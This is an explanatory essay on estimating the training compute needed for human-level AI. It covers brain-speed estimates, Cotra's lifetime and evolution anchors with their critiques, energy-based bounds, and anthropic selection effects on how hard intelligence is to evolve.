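# Estimating the compute AI requires from brains, lifetimes and evolution

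## The brain's speed and the lifetime estimate

Several researchers have tried to estimate how much computation it takes to create human-level intelligence, based on how much ours took to develop or evolve. Some count the brain activity of one person growing up, and others count the activity of every nervous system in evolutionary history. The estimates matter mostly to people who forecast artificial intelligence (AI), who can compare them with the falling price of computation to get a rough date when someone could afford that much.

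These estimates draw on an older argument that human-level AI is feasible. In 1976 the roboticist Hans Moravec compared the problem to inventing flying machines, because people could see from birds, bats and insects that flight was possible long before they managed it themselves. Shulman and Bostrom (2012) quote the comparison at the start of their analysis in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, reduced the argument to two premises: evolution produced human-level intelligence, and if evolution could do it, then people can probably do it too, before long. He supported the second premise by noting that evolution had no foresight or intelligence to start from, so engineers, who have some of both, ought to get there much faster. Chalmers allowed "before long" to mean within centuries. He also listed possible objections, including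 that evolution may have needed a history too complex to duplicate, or an enormous amount of luck.

The human brain shows that intelligence is possible, but not how much computation an AI would need. Researchers usually measure computation in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, on two numbers that a computer stores in a form like scientific notation. Total computation is measured in FLOP, and speed in FLOP per second, written FLOP/s. Because the numbers are so large, researchers write 1e15 for a one followed by fifteen zeros, and they compare figures in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

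Early forecasters mostly asked when computers would match the brain's speed. The standard reply is that a fast machine does nothing interesting without the right program, and Chalmers himself thought software was a bigger bottleneck than hardware. Machine learning changes this objection somewhat, because a modern AI system acquires its abilities through training, in which a computer repeatedly runs the system on examples and adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters. Joseph Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, points out that training turns computation and data into software that nobody would otherwise know how to write. The difficulty of finding the program therefore becomes, at least in part, a quantity of computation. Carlsmith's example is ResNet-152, an image-recognition network that needs about 1e10 FLOP to classify one picture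 and took about 1e19 FLOP, a billion times as much, to train. The total used for training is called training compute, and it differs from the speed, in FLOP/s, at which the finished system has to run.

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), produced the best-known estimate of training compute based on biological figures. Her draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), concerns transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI whose impact on the world is at least as profound as the Industrial Revolution's. She asked how many FLOP it would take to train such a model with the methods of 2020, given two to five years of effort on the design. She used six "biological anchors", each a hypothesis that the training compute required can be estimated from a particular biological quantity. In the announcement, *Draft report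 on AI timelines*, she warned that the specific numbers were "very much in flux". *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from 2026, credits her with foreseeing the gains from ever larger training runs, but rejects her central date, around the 2050s, as no longer plausible.

### Estimates of the brain's speed

Most of Cotra's anchors depend on a figure for the brain's speed. Neurons do not do floating-point arithmetic, so researchers cannot measure this speed directly. They can try to estimate how fast a computer would have to be to do the same work.

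Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, started from the retina, whose function robot vision programs could already imitate. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, and each signals edges or motion in its own patch of the image roughly ten times a second. A vision program needed about 100 computer instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 100 × 1,000,000 × 10, or a billion, instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec estimated that matching the whole brain takes 1e14 instructions per second.

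The last multiplication is the weak step. *Robot Predictions Evolution* describes an earlier version, in which Moravec scaled up the same billion operations by the number of neurons instead of by size and got 1e13. He also projected the falling cost of computers and expected a $10,000 machine to reach that speed by about 2020 or 2030. His hardware forecast was right, and even a little cautious. In 2020 Carlsmith listed the V100, a processor costing about $10,000, at roughly 1e14 FLOP/s. An instruction and a FLOP are not quite the same unit, but the difference is small next to the other uncertainties. Human-level intelligence did not arrive with that hardware, which suggests that running speed alone is a poor guide to when it will.

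In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil also scaled up from brain regions that engineers had modelled, and used a more conservative figure of 1e16 calculations per second.

Estimates for simulating the brain tissue itself vary more widely, because the compute required depends on how much detail the simulation includes. Shulman and Bostrom give figures per neuron from a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Bostrom for whole brain emulation, which means copying a brain's processes in software. A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 FLOP/s. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which reproduces a neuron's electrical behaviour realistically, takes 1,200,000. Dividing each neuron into many compartments raises that by another three or four orders of magnitude, while modelling groups of neurons as larger systems takes two or three orders of magnitude less than the simple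 model. With about 1e11 neurons in a human brain, the total could be anything from 1e11 to 1e21 FLOP/s. Almost all of that range comes from the choice of detail, and neuroscientists do not yet know which details matter for thinking.

Carlsmith investigated the question for Open Philanthropy to inform forecasts like Cotra's. He consulted more than thirty experts and compared four methods. He took the "mechanistic" method most seriously, which estimates the compute needed to model the brain's signalling closely enough to reproduce its performance on tasks. Neurons signal by firing brief electrical pulses, called spikes, across junctions called synapses. A brain has perhaps 1e14 to 1e15 synapses, and each passes 0.1 to 1 spike per second on average, so between 1e13 and 1e15 spikes cross synapses every second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of each one, the total is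 between 1e13 and 1e17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith found this range plausible, and he thought the arguments for a lower figure were stronger than those for a higher one.

He gave less weight to the "functional" method, Moravec's approach of scaling up from a part of the brain that machines can imitate. The retina may be a poor sample of the rest of the brain. The visual cortex might be a better one, but nobody is sure what all of it does. Some estimates from newer neural-network models of retinal cells were also higher than the mechanistic range, though he treated these as weak evidence.

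The "limit" method starts from the brain's limited energy supply. Landauer's principle in physics sets a minimum amount of energy needed to erase a bit of information, which limits how many bits the brain can erase per second. With some further assumptions, this gives a ceiling on the FLOP/s required. Carlsmith thought the true requirement was unlikely to exceed this ceiling, though he did not regard the derivation as airtight. He only sketched the fourth method, which uses the rate at which parts of the brain communicate.

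Overall, Carlsmith judged that 1e15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain's performance on tasks, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 1e21 is needed. He was not estimating the minimum, since a machine might do the same tasks in a different way with less compute. Nor did he claim that the brain has a definite number of FLOP/s. He assumed ample memory and fast enough movement of data, and he left open how hard it would be to create the right software, so his estimate does not imply that a particular computer rated at 1e15 FLOP/s could stand in for a person.

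Even the modest version is uncertain. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, but when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaves like the real one across a wide range of conditions. Much also depended on where his experts placed the burden of proof. Some started from simple models that had had some success and wanted a reason to add anything, while others started from the full biophysical complexity and wanted a reason to leave anything out. Carlsmith suspected that the experts he ended up talking to leaned towards low estimates.

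*Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI* (artificial general intelligence) argues for a still lower estimate. It trims Carlsmith's spike count to between 1e13 and 1e14 per second and treats 1e14 FLOP/s, about the speed of one retail gaming graphics card, as a very conservative upper bound. A commenter accepted 1e14 spikes per second as the better central estimate but objected that these events are very sparse and that graphics chips run neural circuits in a fundamentally different way. This seems to be a good objection to the graphics card comparison, but a poor one to the FLOP figure itself. An ordinary chip has to fetch a connection's strength from memory before using it, and if the connections in use are scattered, the arithmetic units may spend most of their time waiting. Carlsmith's assumption about data movement sets this problem aside.

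### The lifetime anchor

Given a speed, the simplest of Cotra's anchors takes one multiplication. She used 1e15 FLOP/s for the brain and allowed a billion seconds, about 32 years, for an infant to grow into an adult at peak productivity:

1e15 FLOP/s × 1e9 s = 1e24 FLOP

The age chosen matters little, since counting only the years up to 18 would reduce the total by less than half. The brain's assumed speed matters far more, as can be seen by multiplying the other speed estimates by the same billion seconds.

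| Estimate of the brain's speed | Operations per second | Total over a billion seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, scaling by neuron count | 1e13 | 1e22 |
| Moravec, scaling by size | 1e14 | 1e23 |
| Carlsmith, central figure | 1e15 | 1e24 |
| Carlsmith, plausible range | 1e13 to 1e17 | 1e22 to 1e26 |
| Kurzweil | 1e16 | 1e25 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley model of every neuron | about 1e17 | about 1e26 |

Even in 2020, 1e24 FLOP was a modest amount of compute. The AI company DeepMind had used about 1e23 FLOP to train AlphaStar, its system for playing the video game StarCraft II. Cotra did not believe that ten times as much compute would produce transformative AI, and she gave four reasons to expect the requirement to be well above 1e24 FLOP, even if a human lifetime is the right starting point.

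AI systems learn from far more experience than people do. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, trained on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). A person would need about 100 billion seconds to read that much, which is 100 times the one-billion-second lifetime that Cotra uses. OpenAI's system for the game Dota 2 trained on 200 lifetimes of play and AlphaStar on 10,000, yet none of the three systems was close to transformative.

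Cotra expected a transformative model to need about ten times the brain's FLOP/s, because human designs tend to be less efficient than biological ones. Bigger models also need more training data. A model that runs at ten times the FLOP/s therefore takes something like a hundred times as much compute to train, because it uses about ten times as much compute on each data point and needs about ten times as many data points.

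Cotra also drew on a brief comparison between human technologies and their natural counterparts by Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised Open Philanthropy. The artificial versions tended to be one to three orders of magnitude worse in energy consumption and three to five orders of magnitude worse in manufacturing cost. Cotra thought running a brain was more like consumption and a lifetime of learning was more like manufacture, so the larger penalty seemed the relevant one. Such analogies are loose, and she did not rely heavily on any one of them. Her last reason was that babies may start with useful expectations about the world, which a machine would have to acquire.

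She "somewhat arbitrarily" raised the central estimate by three orders of magnitude, from 1e24 to 1e27 FLOP. This factor of 1,000 is at the low end of Christiano's range for manufacture. It also matches a model that runs at ten times the brain's speed and is trained on GPT-3's hundred lifetimes. On the lifetime hypothesis, she therefore gave an even chance that a thousand childhoods' worth of computation would be enough. Her distribution around this median was very wide, with a standard deviation of about five orders of magnitude and a long tail towards higher requirements.

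A second adjustment raises the median from 1e27 to 1e28 FLOP. The research group Epoch AI gives both numbers in its summary of the report, and describes 1e27 as the result of plugging in the brain's FLOP/s. That is a little misleading, since multiplication alone gives 1e24 and Cotra then shifts the estimate up a thousandfold. Cotra made the second adjustment because her wide distribution put a good deal of probability on amounts of computation that companies could already afford. She reasoned that if such amounts were sufficient, some company would probably have trained a transformative model, or at least one with a massive economic effect. So she set the probability of anything below AlphaStar's 1e23 FLOP to zero and left everything above 1e27 alone. In between, she applied a discount that shrank steadily on a logarithmic scale, so that a requirement of 1e25 kept about half its original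 probability. This removed about 30% of the distribution, nearly all of it from the low end, and the median of what remained was about ten times higher.

### Why Cotra gave the lifetime anchor little credence

Even after both adjustments, Cotra thought the hypothesis unlikely and gave it a weight of only 5%, partly because of the same observation about companies. AlphaStar had cost around $1 million to train. If the lifetime anchor was right, there was a large probability that somebody could have bought transformative AI for between $30 million and $1 billion, and many companies had that much money. Investors would have had to misprice the whole industry, and machine learning would have had to go from adding hundreds of billions of dollars a year to the world economy to adding hundreds of trillions, with growth jumping from about 3% to about 30% a year and no stage in between. Cotra expected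 to see more signs of this than she did, though she did not think that markets are always efficient or that technology always advances smoothly.

This is reasonable evidence against 1e23 FLOP and weaker evidence against 1e26. Her question allowed researchers two to five years to work out a design, and by 2020 nobody had made a serious attempt of that length with a budget a thousand times AlphaStar's. A company that did not yet know whether scale would be profitable might well have held back whether the lifetime anchor was true or false. Her sliding discount allows for some of this. She also wrote that the market argument amounted to "almost a factor of ~2" against the hypothesis, which seems a bit strong given that the cut had removed only 30% of its probability. The argument was about what companies had done by 2020, so the results of the larger training runs since then supersede it.

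Cotra also challenged the anchor by asking what would have to be true for it to be right, and she saw two possibilities. One was that a much smaller model, running at perhaps 1e11 or 1e12 FLOP/s, would be enough if it could learn from stretches of experience only one to ten seconds long. But that would make human designs a thousand or more times as efficient as the brain, when engineers usually fall short of nature on such measures. The other was that a model of about the brain's size could learn from far less data than the trends of 2020 suggested. Cotra knew of no plausible way to achieve that within a few years.

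The amount of data that systems like GPT-3 need is one of her reasons for raising the estimate a thousandfold, and also one of her reasons for doubting the hypothesis altogether. Once she has raised the estimate to allow for a hundred lifetimes of data, GPT-3's need for that much data should count less against the adjusted hypothesis. This doesn't answer her other objections to the anchor, but it suggests that 5% may have been a little low even by her own reasoning.

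A more basic objection is that the lifetime estimate starts counting too late. A newborn's brain is the product of hundreds of millions of years of selection, and babies may be born with some grasp of what faces look like, how language is structured, or the fact that objects have edges. If so, childhood is only the last stage of a much longer training process, and an estimate that begins at birth leaves out the earlier stages.

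Cotra kept the anchor but counted the head start as the last of her four reasons for the thousandfold shift. She reasoned that researchers might need some trial and error to build such expectations into a model, or that the model might need a fixed amount of extra learning at the beginning to catch up.

A stronger reply is that the genome is too small to list the brain's connection strengths the way a trained AI model's file lists its own. Human DNA holds about 750 megabytes of information, some of it for the rest of the body, while the brain has at least 1e14 synapses, or more than 100,000 for every byte. At most, the genome can hold a plan for growing the brain and rules by which the brain learns. It therefore looks more like the code that researchers write before training starts, with childhood as the training.

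The strength of this reply depends on how much compute it takes to find those 750 megabytes. A short program can still be very hard to discover, and evolution tested its variants on an immense number of animals. If AI researchers can design an equivalent by thinking about the problem, the lifetime figure plus some extra is a fair guess at the compute required. If they can only find one by searching as blindly as evolution did, they also need compute for the search, and the compute for a single childhood is negligible by comparison.

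## Estimating the computation of evolution

Shulman and Bostrom (2012) and Cotra (2020) estimated how much computation evolution's search took. Both estimates multiply the number of nervous systems alive at a typical moment by the computation each does per second and by the time evolution took.

Shulman and Bostrom start counting from the first nervous systems, less than a billion years ago, because engineers can run their machines on mains electricity and do not need to reinvent the chemistry of the cell. This leaves out most of life, including the 4e30 to 6e30 bacteria and other prokaryotes alive today. *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?* (2018) quotes a wider count by Matt Mahoney, a specialist in data compression. He assumes 1e31 cells, each with a million DNA base pairs, replicating every million seconds for three billion years, which comes to 1e48 copying operations. Including the work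 of reading genes and building proteins raises this to about 1e50.

Copying a base pair is not the same as a FLOP, but Mahoney's figure suggests how much the estimate depends on the starting point. *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence* (2021) describes a trade-off in simulating evolution, where a simpler starting organism takes less effort to design but more computation to evolve. It suggests starting from a digital equivalent of multicellular life. Starting with neurons assumes that none of the difficulty came earlier, but the computer scientist Eric Baum has argued that the way genomes are organised was already a valuable discovery for later evolution to build on.

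### Shulman and Bostrom's neuron count

A simulated evolution would need much more computation to test a new variant than to produce it, because measuring an animal's fitness requires running its brain while it develops, learns and behaves. Shulman and Bostrom therefore count neurons instead of animals. They assume 1e19 insects with 1e5 neurons each, as many as a fruit fly has, for a total of 1e24. The number of neurons per insect is deliberately high, since most small insects may have only a few thousand. They then multiply the total by ten to include all other animals, which gives 1e25 neurons. Before agriculture, humans contributed fewer than 1e18 of these.

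They then ask how fast a computer would have to be to rerun a billion years of this in one year. It would have to simulate 1e25 neurons at a billion times their natural speed, so it would need 1e34 times the FLOP/s required to simulate one neuron in real time. Multiplying by the 3e7 seconds in a year gives the total FLOP, which can be compared with training compute.

| Model of the neuron | FLOP/s per neuron | Speed needed (FLOP/s) | Total (FLOP) |
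|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons modelled together | 1 to 10 | 1e34 to 1e35 | 3e41 to 3e42 |
| Very simple neuron | 1,000 | 1e37 | 3e44 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley | 1,200,000 | 1e40 | 4e47 |
| Many compartments per neuron | 1e9 to 1e10 | 1e43 to 1e44 | 4e50 to 4e51 |

The paper gives a range of 1e31 to 1e44 FLOP/s. The upper end agrees with the paper's inputs, but the lower end seems to be a thousand times too low, and should be 1e34. A speed of 1e31 would require each neuron to use a thousandth of a FLOP per second, which is the result of taking three orders of magnitude off 1 instead of 1,000. The paper's comparison with real computers also fits 1e34 better. The fastest supercomputer at the time ran at 1e16 FLOP/s, and ordinary computers were improving tenfold every 6.7 years. A century at that rate would add about fifteen orders of magnitude and reach 1e31, yet Shulman and Bostrom conclude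 that a century would not be enough.

### Cotra's worm count

Cotra estimates the total directly. Nearly all animals have neurons, so she dates the first nervous systems to when animals split from other complex life, around 600 million years ago. She rounds this to 1e16 seconds. For the typical ancestor she takes a nematode, a tiny worm, and assumes that 1e21 of them were alive at any moment. *C. elegans* has about 7,500 synapses, and she allows 1e4 FLOP/s per worm, or slightly more than one per synapse:

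1e16 s × 1e21 animals × 1e4 FLOP/s = 1e41 FLOP

Worms dominate the estimate because there are so many of them and they have existed for hundreds of millions of years. At 1e15 FLOP/s, one human brain computes as much as a hundred billion worms, but 1e21 worms compute as much as ten billion human brains, which is more than there are people today. People became numerous only recently. Ten million people living for 300,000 years would add about 1e35 FLOP, a millionth of the total.

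Insects are a bigger omission. Cotra's figure for a worm is about 33 FLOP/s per neuron. At that rate, Shulman and Bostrom's 1e24 insect neurons would do three times as much computation as all the worms. At the rate of a human neuron, about 1e4 FLOP/s, they would do a thousand times as much. Insect neurons have fewer connections than human ones, and 1e24 is a high estimate of their number, so the true figure is probably between these two. Cotra wrote that she had not investigated these inputs very thoroughly. 1e41 looks more likely to be too low than too high as an estimate of what animal brains have computed, perhaps by one or two orders of magnitude.

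### Evolution as a search method

In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, a review of objections to the 1e41 figure, Ahuja and Schmidt point out that critics often confuse how much computation evolution did with how much engineers would need to get the same result with a process like evolution. A better count of insects changes the estimate of what evolution did. The wastefulness of natural selection matters only to the second question, because engineers might be able to avoid some of the waste and get the same result with less computation.

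A deliberate search for intelligence could avoid much of evolution's wasted computation. Shulman and Bostrom point out that natural selection favors intelligence only when it leads to more offspring overall. A bigger brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature, and in a deadly environment an animal may not live long enough to benefit from learning. Much of selection's power goes into other things, such as the continuing competition between immune systems and parasites. Evolution keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, and it can't use the result of one mutation to predict the effect of a similar one. It also gets stuck in local optima, designs that every small change makes worse even though a better design exists further away. An engineer could notice this and change the conditions, or set a series of intelligence tests that get harder in small steps.

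Cotra adds that populations in nature are as large as the food supply allows, which is probably far larger than an efficient search would use. Survival is also a noisy test of ability, since clever animals often die by accident.

The size of these savings is unclear. Shulman and Bostrom say they could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and that they know of no good basis for an estimate. These savings would reduce Cotra's total to 1e36, 1e31 or 1e16 FLOP. The last figure is absurdly low, because a gaming graphics card can do that much computation in a couple of minutes. A saving of 25 orders of magnitude is only believable if the starting figure is near the top of Shulman and Bostrom's range, where it would leave about 4e26 FLOP.

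The AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn argues more specifically in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* that engineers already have a much better search method than evolution, gradient descent. After each batch of examples, the computer calculates whether slightly increasing each parameter would make the system's errors larger or smaller, then adjusts all the parameters at once. Natural selection gets much less information from each trial, since an animal's whole life yields little more than a number of surviving offspring. Hobbhahn also argues that AI systems can learn a great deal from existing human knowledge and so skip large parts of evolution. He cut the evolution anchor's weight from Cotra's 10% to 3%, and later wrote that his disagreements with her report had only become stronger.

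Experience with AI systems supports him. Cotra notes that AlphaStar's whole training run used less computation than the worms in her estimate do in one second. If engineers were no better at searching than evolution, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the first jellyfish-like animals. Ahuja and Schmidt make the same comparison with GPT-4, which Epoch AI estimated at 2.1e25 FLOP, equivalent to two seconds of evolution. These systems learned from human games and text, so part of their ability comes from brains that evolution had already produced. But engineers can use that material too, so a forecast of the computation they need should account for it.

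Hobbhahn's argument makes the evolution anchor less suitable as a central estimate but more suitable as an upper bound, which is mainly what Cotra wanted it for. She thought it about 90% likely that 1e41 FLOP or less would be enough with the methods of 2020, and she could see a case for 75%. She also set the anchor's median at 1e41, without lowering it for the improvements she expected engineers to make. She gave two reasons. First, she might have undercounted evolution's computation, for example by ignoring the forerunners of neurons or the compute needed to simulate DNA in very simple animals. Second, one version of her anchor for a large neural network trained by gradient descent had a median as high as 1e38. Lowering the evolution anchor by several orders of magnitude would have put it below that, which seemed wrong for a hypothesis that engineers' search methods work less well. She called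 leaving the figure alone "an easy fudge". It may be about right as a compromise, but it relies on a possible undercount to offset a known advantage of engineers, and nobody has shown that the two are of similar size.

### The cost of an environment

The most common argument for a higher figure is that brains evolve in an environment, which also has to be simulated. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, makes this argument in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*. A computer that trains a Go player has to keep track of the board as well as run the player. Similarly, a computer that reruns evolution has to work out what every animal sees, touches and eats. A count of neurons leaves this computation out because nature provided the environment.

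Sempere notes that the video game Minecraft needs about 5e11 FLOP/s and that a supercomputer built to simulate the atmosphere runs at 6e16 FLOP/s. Ahuja and Schmidt calculated how much computation simulating such environments would add over evolutionary time, using an older atmospheric simulation that ran at 4e13 FLOP/s. They got 5e27 FLOP for Minecraft and 4e29 FLOP for the atmosphere. Even Sempere's larger machine would add only about 6e32 FLOP, which is negligible next to 1e41 FLOP.

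These additions are tiny because each covers a single, coarse world that all the animals share. If every worm needed its own copy of Minecraft, the total would be 5e48 FLOP. Between these extremes, an engineer could use as much compute on the environment as on the neurons. This would only double the total, and it would be enough to run one copy of Minecraft for every 25 square metres of the Earth's surface. That might be plenty of detail for a large animal, but it would poorly imitate the soil around a nematode, which is full of bacteria and chemical traces.

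Simulating evolution at the level of atoms gives a completely different estimate. Ahuja and Schmidt describe a calculation by a blogger called Meandering Moose, who starts with 1e10 people made of 1e28 atoms each. He multiplies by a million to cover other organisms and the environment, then assumes one FLOP per atom per second for 1e16 seconds, which gives 1e60 FLOP. The factor of a million is a guess, and one FLOP per atom per second is far too low. Molecular simulations usually advance in steps of about 1e-15 seconds and calculate the forces between atoms at each step, so a true simulation at this level would need much more than 1e60 FLOP.

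A realistic simulated environment seems unnecessary, though. Shulman and Bostrom argue that the best environment for evolving intelligence is unlikely to be the one that copies nature most closely. Engineers could design an environment that rewards abstract reasoning instead of fast reflexes or sharp eyesight, and AI programs already learn in environments as simple as a board game or a set of mathematical statements. Engineers could also test an animal's abilities without simulating its whole life. Using robots would provide a realistic environment without simulating one, but robots have to act in real time, so repeating important stages of evolution with them might take millions of years.

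This is a good answer for engineers, but once they design their own world, they no longer have evolution's example to show that their method will work. Ahuja and Schmidt ran into this problem when they spent about fifteen hours looking for the simplest world that could produce intelligence. They gave up partly because any answer would rest on speculation about what evolution could have done with less. Someone who trusts the evolution anchor because evolution succeeded has to assume conditions something like evolution's, and then cannot be sure that 1e41 is enough.

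Jennifer Lin, in a review of Cotra's report that Ahuja and Schmidt summarise, also argued that a rerun would need a complex environment and simulated bodies to connect the brains to it. She thought that virtual reality technology was good enough for this, but that it could take up a large share of the computation. Her more original objection is that the search might not cover the right designs. Brains have tangled networks with a lot of feedback, their cells follow complicated rules, and their structure changes during life. The designs that AI researchers were using in 2020 may not include anything equivalent. If so, a search among those designs could fail even if it used 1e41 FLOP.

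Lin suggests estimating the size of the space that evolution explored and then the compute needed to search it, where checking every possibility would set the upper limit. That limit is too high to be useful. A genome of 750 megabytes has about 6 billion bits, so the number of possible genomes has well over a billion digits. Evolution cannot have checked them all, since by Baum's rough estimate only 1e30 to 1e40 creatures have ever lived. The objection is still serious, because it does not depend on how accurately anyone counts neurons. Cotra's 10% chance that even evolution's compute would not be enough has to include the chance that the objection is right.

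### An estimate from the Earth's energy

Another approach uses energy instead of counting animals. Every physical computation uses energy, so the energy that reaches the Earth limits how much computation could have happened here. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, made such an estimate, and Ahuja and Schmidt set out the steps.

The Earth takes in about 4e24 joules from the Sun each year and radiates the same amount back into space. Landauer's minimum for erasing one bit is *kT* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature. At 3 kelvin, roughly the temperature of empty space, this is about 3e-23 joules, so the yearly energy could pay for at most 1e47 erasures. Erdil then makes four corrections:

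- The Earth's surface is at about 300 kelvin, which raises the cost of an erasure a hundredfold and removes 2 orders of magnitude.
- One FLOP probably takes 100 to 1,000 erasures, which removes 2 to 3.
- Real physical systems use far more than the minimum energy, which removes 4 to 5.
- Most of the Earth's energy has nothing to do with evolution, which removes another 2 to 3.

Together these remove 10 to 13 orders of magnitude and leave between 1e34 and 1e37 FLOP per year. Erdil chooses 1e36, which gives 1e45 FLOP over a billion years, 10,000 times Cotra's total. He defends this loose limit in *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, arguing that a tighter one is much harder to justify for a process that nobody understands very well.

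Ahuja and Schmidt tried to tighten the upper bound by replacing the Landauer limit with the efficiency of the human body, dividing the energy a person takes in from food by the brain's FLOP/s. It seems safe to assume that the average joule of sunlight produced less computation than the average joule of human food. Using food energy gave an upper bound of about 2e40 FLOP, and using the energy of the brain alone gave 6e40. Both are slightly below Cotra's 1e41. Their best guesses were lower, at about 2e37 and 9e37.

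The new conversion rate cannot explain most of this reduction. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so at 1e15 FLOP/s it uses 2e-14 joules per FLOP. Erdil's corrections already imply a similar figure, between 3e-15 and 3e-13. All the energy that the Earth received in a billion years would be enough for 2e47 FLOP at the brain's efficiency, or about 4e46 at the body's. To reach 2e40, Ahuja and Schmidt must be counting only about a millionth of that energy as relevant, whereas Erdil counted a hundredth or a thousandth.

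A cut that large is reasonable for nervous systems alone, because plants capture only about a thousandth of the sunlight, animals get a fraction of what plants capture, and neurons use a small part of that. But the result then estimates what neurons did, much like Cotra's, and depends on the same uncertain figure for the brain's speed. It gives her total some support but does not replace Erdil's 1e45 as a limit on everything living things could have computed.

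Neither version is an upper limit on the computation needed to rerun evolution. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy only for erasing information, and most natural processes erase very little. When water flows around a swimming animal, its molecules collide constantly but erase almost no information, while a computer simulating the flow molecule by molecule would have to use energy to compute every collision. Ahuja and Schmidt accept that simulating a process can take more energy than the process itself, so even the Earth's whole energy supply might not be enough to simulate its history exactly. An energy limit also covers only one planet, so it leaves out any failed attempts on others.

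## Correcting for selection effects and hard steps

All of these figures describe one planet where evolution produced human-level intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom compare two explanations for this. In the first, small improvements lead all the way from simple nervous systems to human brains, and most planets with life develop human-level intelligence. In the second, workable designs for intelligence are so rare that evolution finds one on only one in 1e1000 planets with life. Under either explanation, every civilisation would find that evolution had produced it, so we can't tell which is right from the fact that humans exist. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because there are no observers on the planets where intelligence didn't evolve.

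If only one in a million reruns of Earth's history would produce intelligence, engineers should expect to need about a million reruns, which would raise Cotra's estimate from 1e41 to 1e47 FLOP.

### What existence is evidence for

Philosophers disagree about what people can infer from their own existence. Shulman and Bostrom explain the two main views with a coin toss. God flips a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. Each person is alone in a numbered room. A woman who knows all this finds that she is in room 7.

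Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), she should reason as if she were a random member of the set of all observers of her kind (her reference class). Before she sees the number, heads and tails are equally likely. After heads, everybody has a room numbered from 1 to 10, but after tails only 1% of people do. Seeing the 7 therefore makes heads a hundred times as likely as tails.

Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), she should also favour, other things equal, hypotheses on which more observers like her exist. Before she looks at her number, tails is therefore a hundred times as likely as heads, because it creates a hundred times as many people. Seeing the 7 then raises the odds of heads by the same factor, so the two end up equally likely.

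Applied to evolution, SIA strongly favours the hypothesis that intelligence evolves easily, because that would produce up to 1e1000 times as many observers like us. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that even if all the other evidence favoured the hypothesis that intelligence is hard to evolve by a trillion trillion to one, a believer in SIA should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that this hypothesis was false. But if intelligence usually arose quickly, few civilisations would find themselves on a planet as old as Earth with no aliens in sight, so SIA doesn't favour the easiest possible evolution.

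SIA seems suspicious because it draws such strong conclusions from so little evidence. It also implies that anyone who gives any chance to a universe with infinitely many observers like them must become certain of it. In *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) object to a related method with the example of Alice, who has spent her whole life in a cell. Her initial uncertainty about the chance that a habitable planet develops life spans many orders of magnitude. If she then takes into account only that somebody with her memories exists, she becomes 99.9% sure that the chance is above one in a thousand. The paper adds the condition that Alice is a random pick from all the observers who exist. This cancels the extra weight on universes with more observers, so she learns only that the chance is high enough for somebody to exist somewhere, which seems more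 sensible given how little she has seen.

SSA gives a similar answer if the reference class is evolved intelligent beings, because all of them come from planets where intelligence evolved. But it allows conclusions about traits that observers like us didn't need in order to evolve. Suppose echolocation exists either on every planet with observers like us or on only 1% of them. Finding echolocating bats on Earth multiplies the odds of the first hypothesis against the second by 100. To learn about intelligence this way, researchers have to look at animals outside the human lineage and at the timing of evolution.

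### Clever animals outside the human line

Human existence did not require octopuses, crows or elephants to become clever, so their abilities are fair evidence that evolving from a worm to an animal as intelligent as a crow did not take extraordinary luck. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike animal with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses went on to develop large brains, memory, visual signals and tool use. Crows and their relatives split from the human line about 300 million years ago. A crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook, without training, to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants split off about 100 million years ago and seem comparable to great apes in tool use and empathy.

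In *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman offers three interpretations of this. Human-level intelligence may be fairly easy to evolve from a wormlike ancestor. There may be a hard step between a crow's intelligence and a human's. Or the common ancestor may already have had an unusually good brain design, which all these animals inherited.

The last possibility is difficult to rule out. Eyes evolved in many lineages and have very different structures, but they all use light-sensitive proteins that the common ancestor already had. A similarly obscure inherited trait might have made large brains possible. According to Shulman and Bostrom, nervous systems evolved only once, so finding many intelligent animals can't show that nervous systems evolve easily.

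The evidence also doesn't cover the final stage, from complex brains to human-level intelligence. An octopus's brain may work in a way that evolution could not have extended much further, just as a chess program can beat any person at chess without being much use for anything else. But the absence of a second human-level species doesn't prove that the final stage was hard. The first species to reach that level may usually prevent others from following, and humans have wiped out their closest relatives. So the animals provide good evidence about the evolution from simple nervous systems to complex brains, but very little about earlier or later stages.

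### Carter's hard steps

Humans appeared when Earth was about 4.5 billion years old, and the brightening Sun will probably make the planet uninhabitable in another 1.1 billion. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter argued that this late arrival suggests we were lucky, because intelligence normally takes much longer to evolve than a planet stays habitable. Nothing obvious connects the speed of evolution to the lifetime of a star, so he thought it implausible that the two timescales would happen to match. If intelligence typically evolved much faster than stars age, it should have appeared on a much younger Earth. If it typically takes far longer, most planets become uninhabitable first, and where intelligence does evolve, it often appears late, as it did on Earth.

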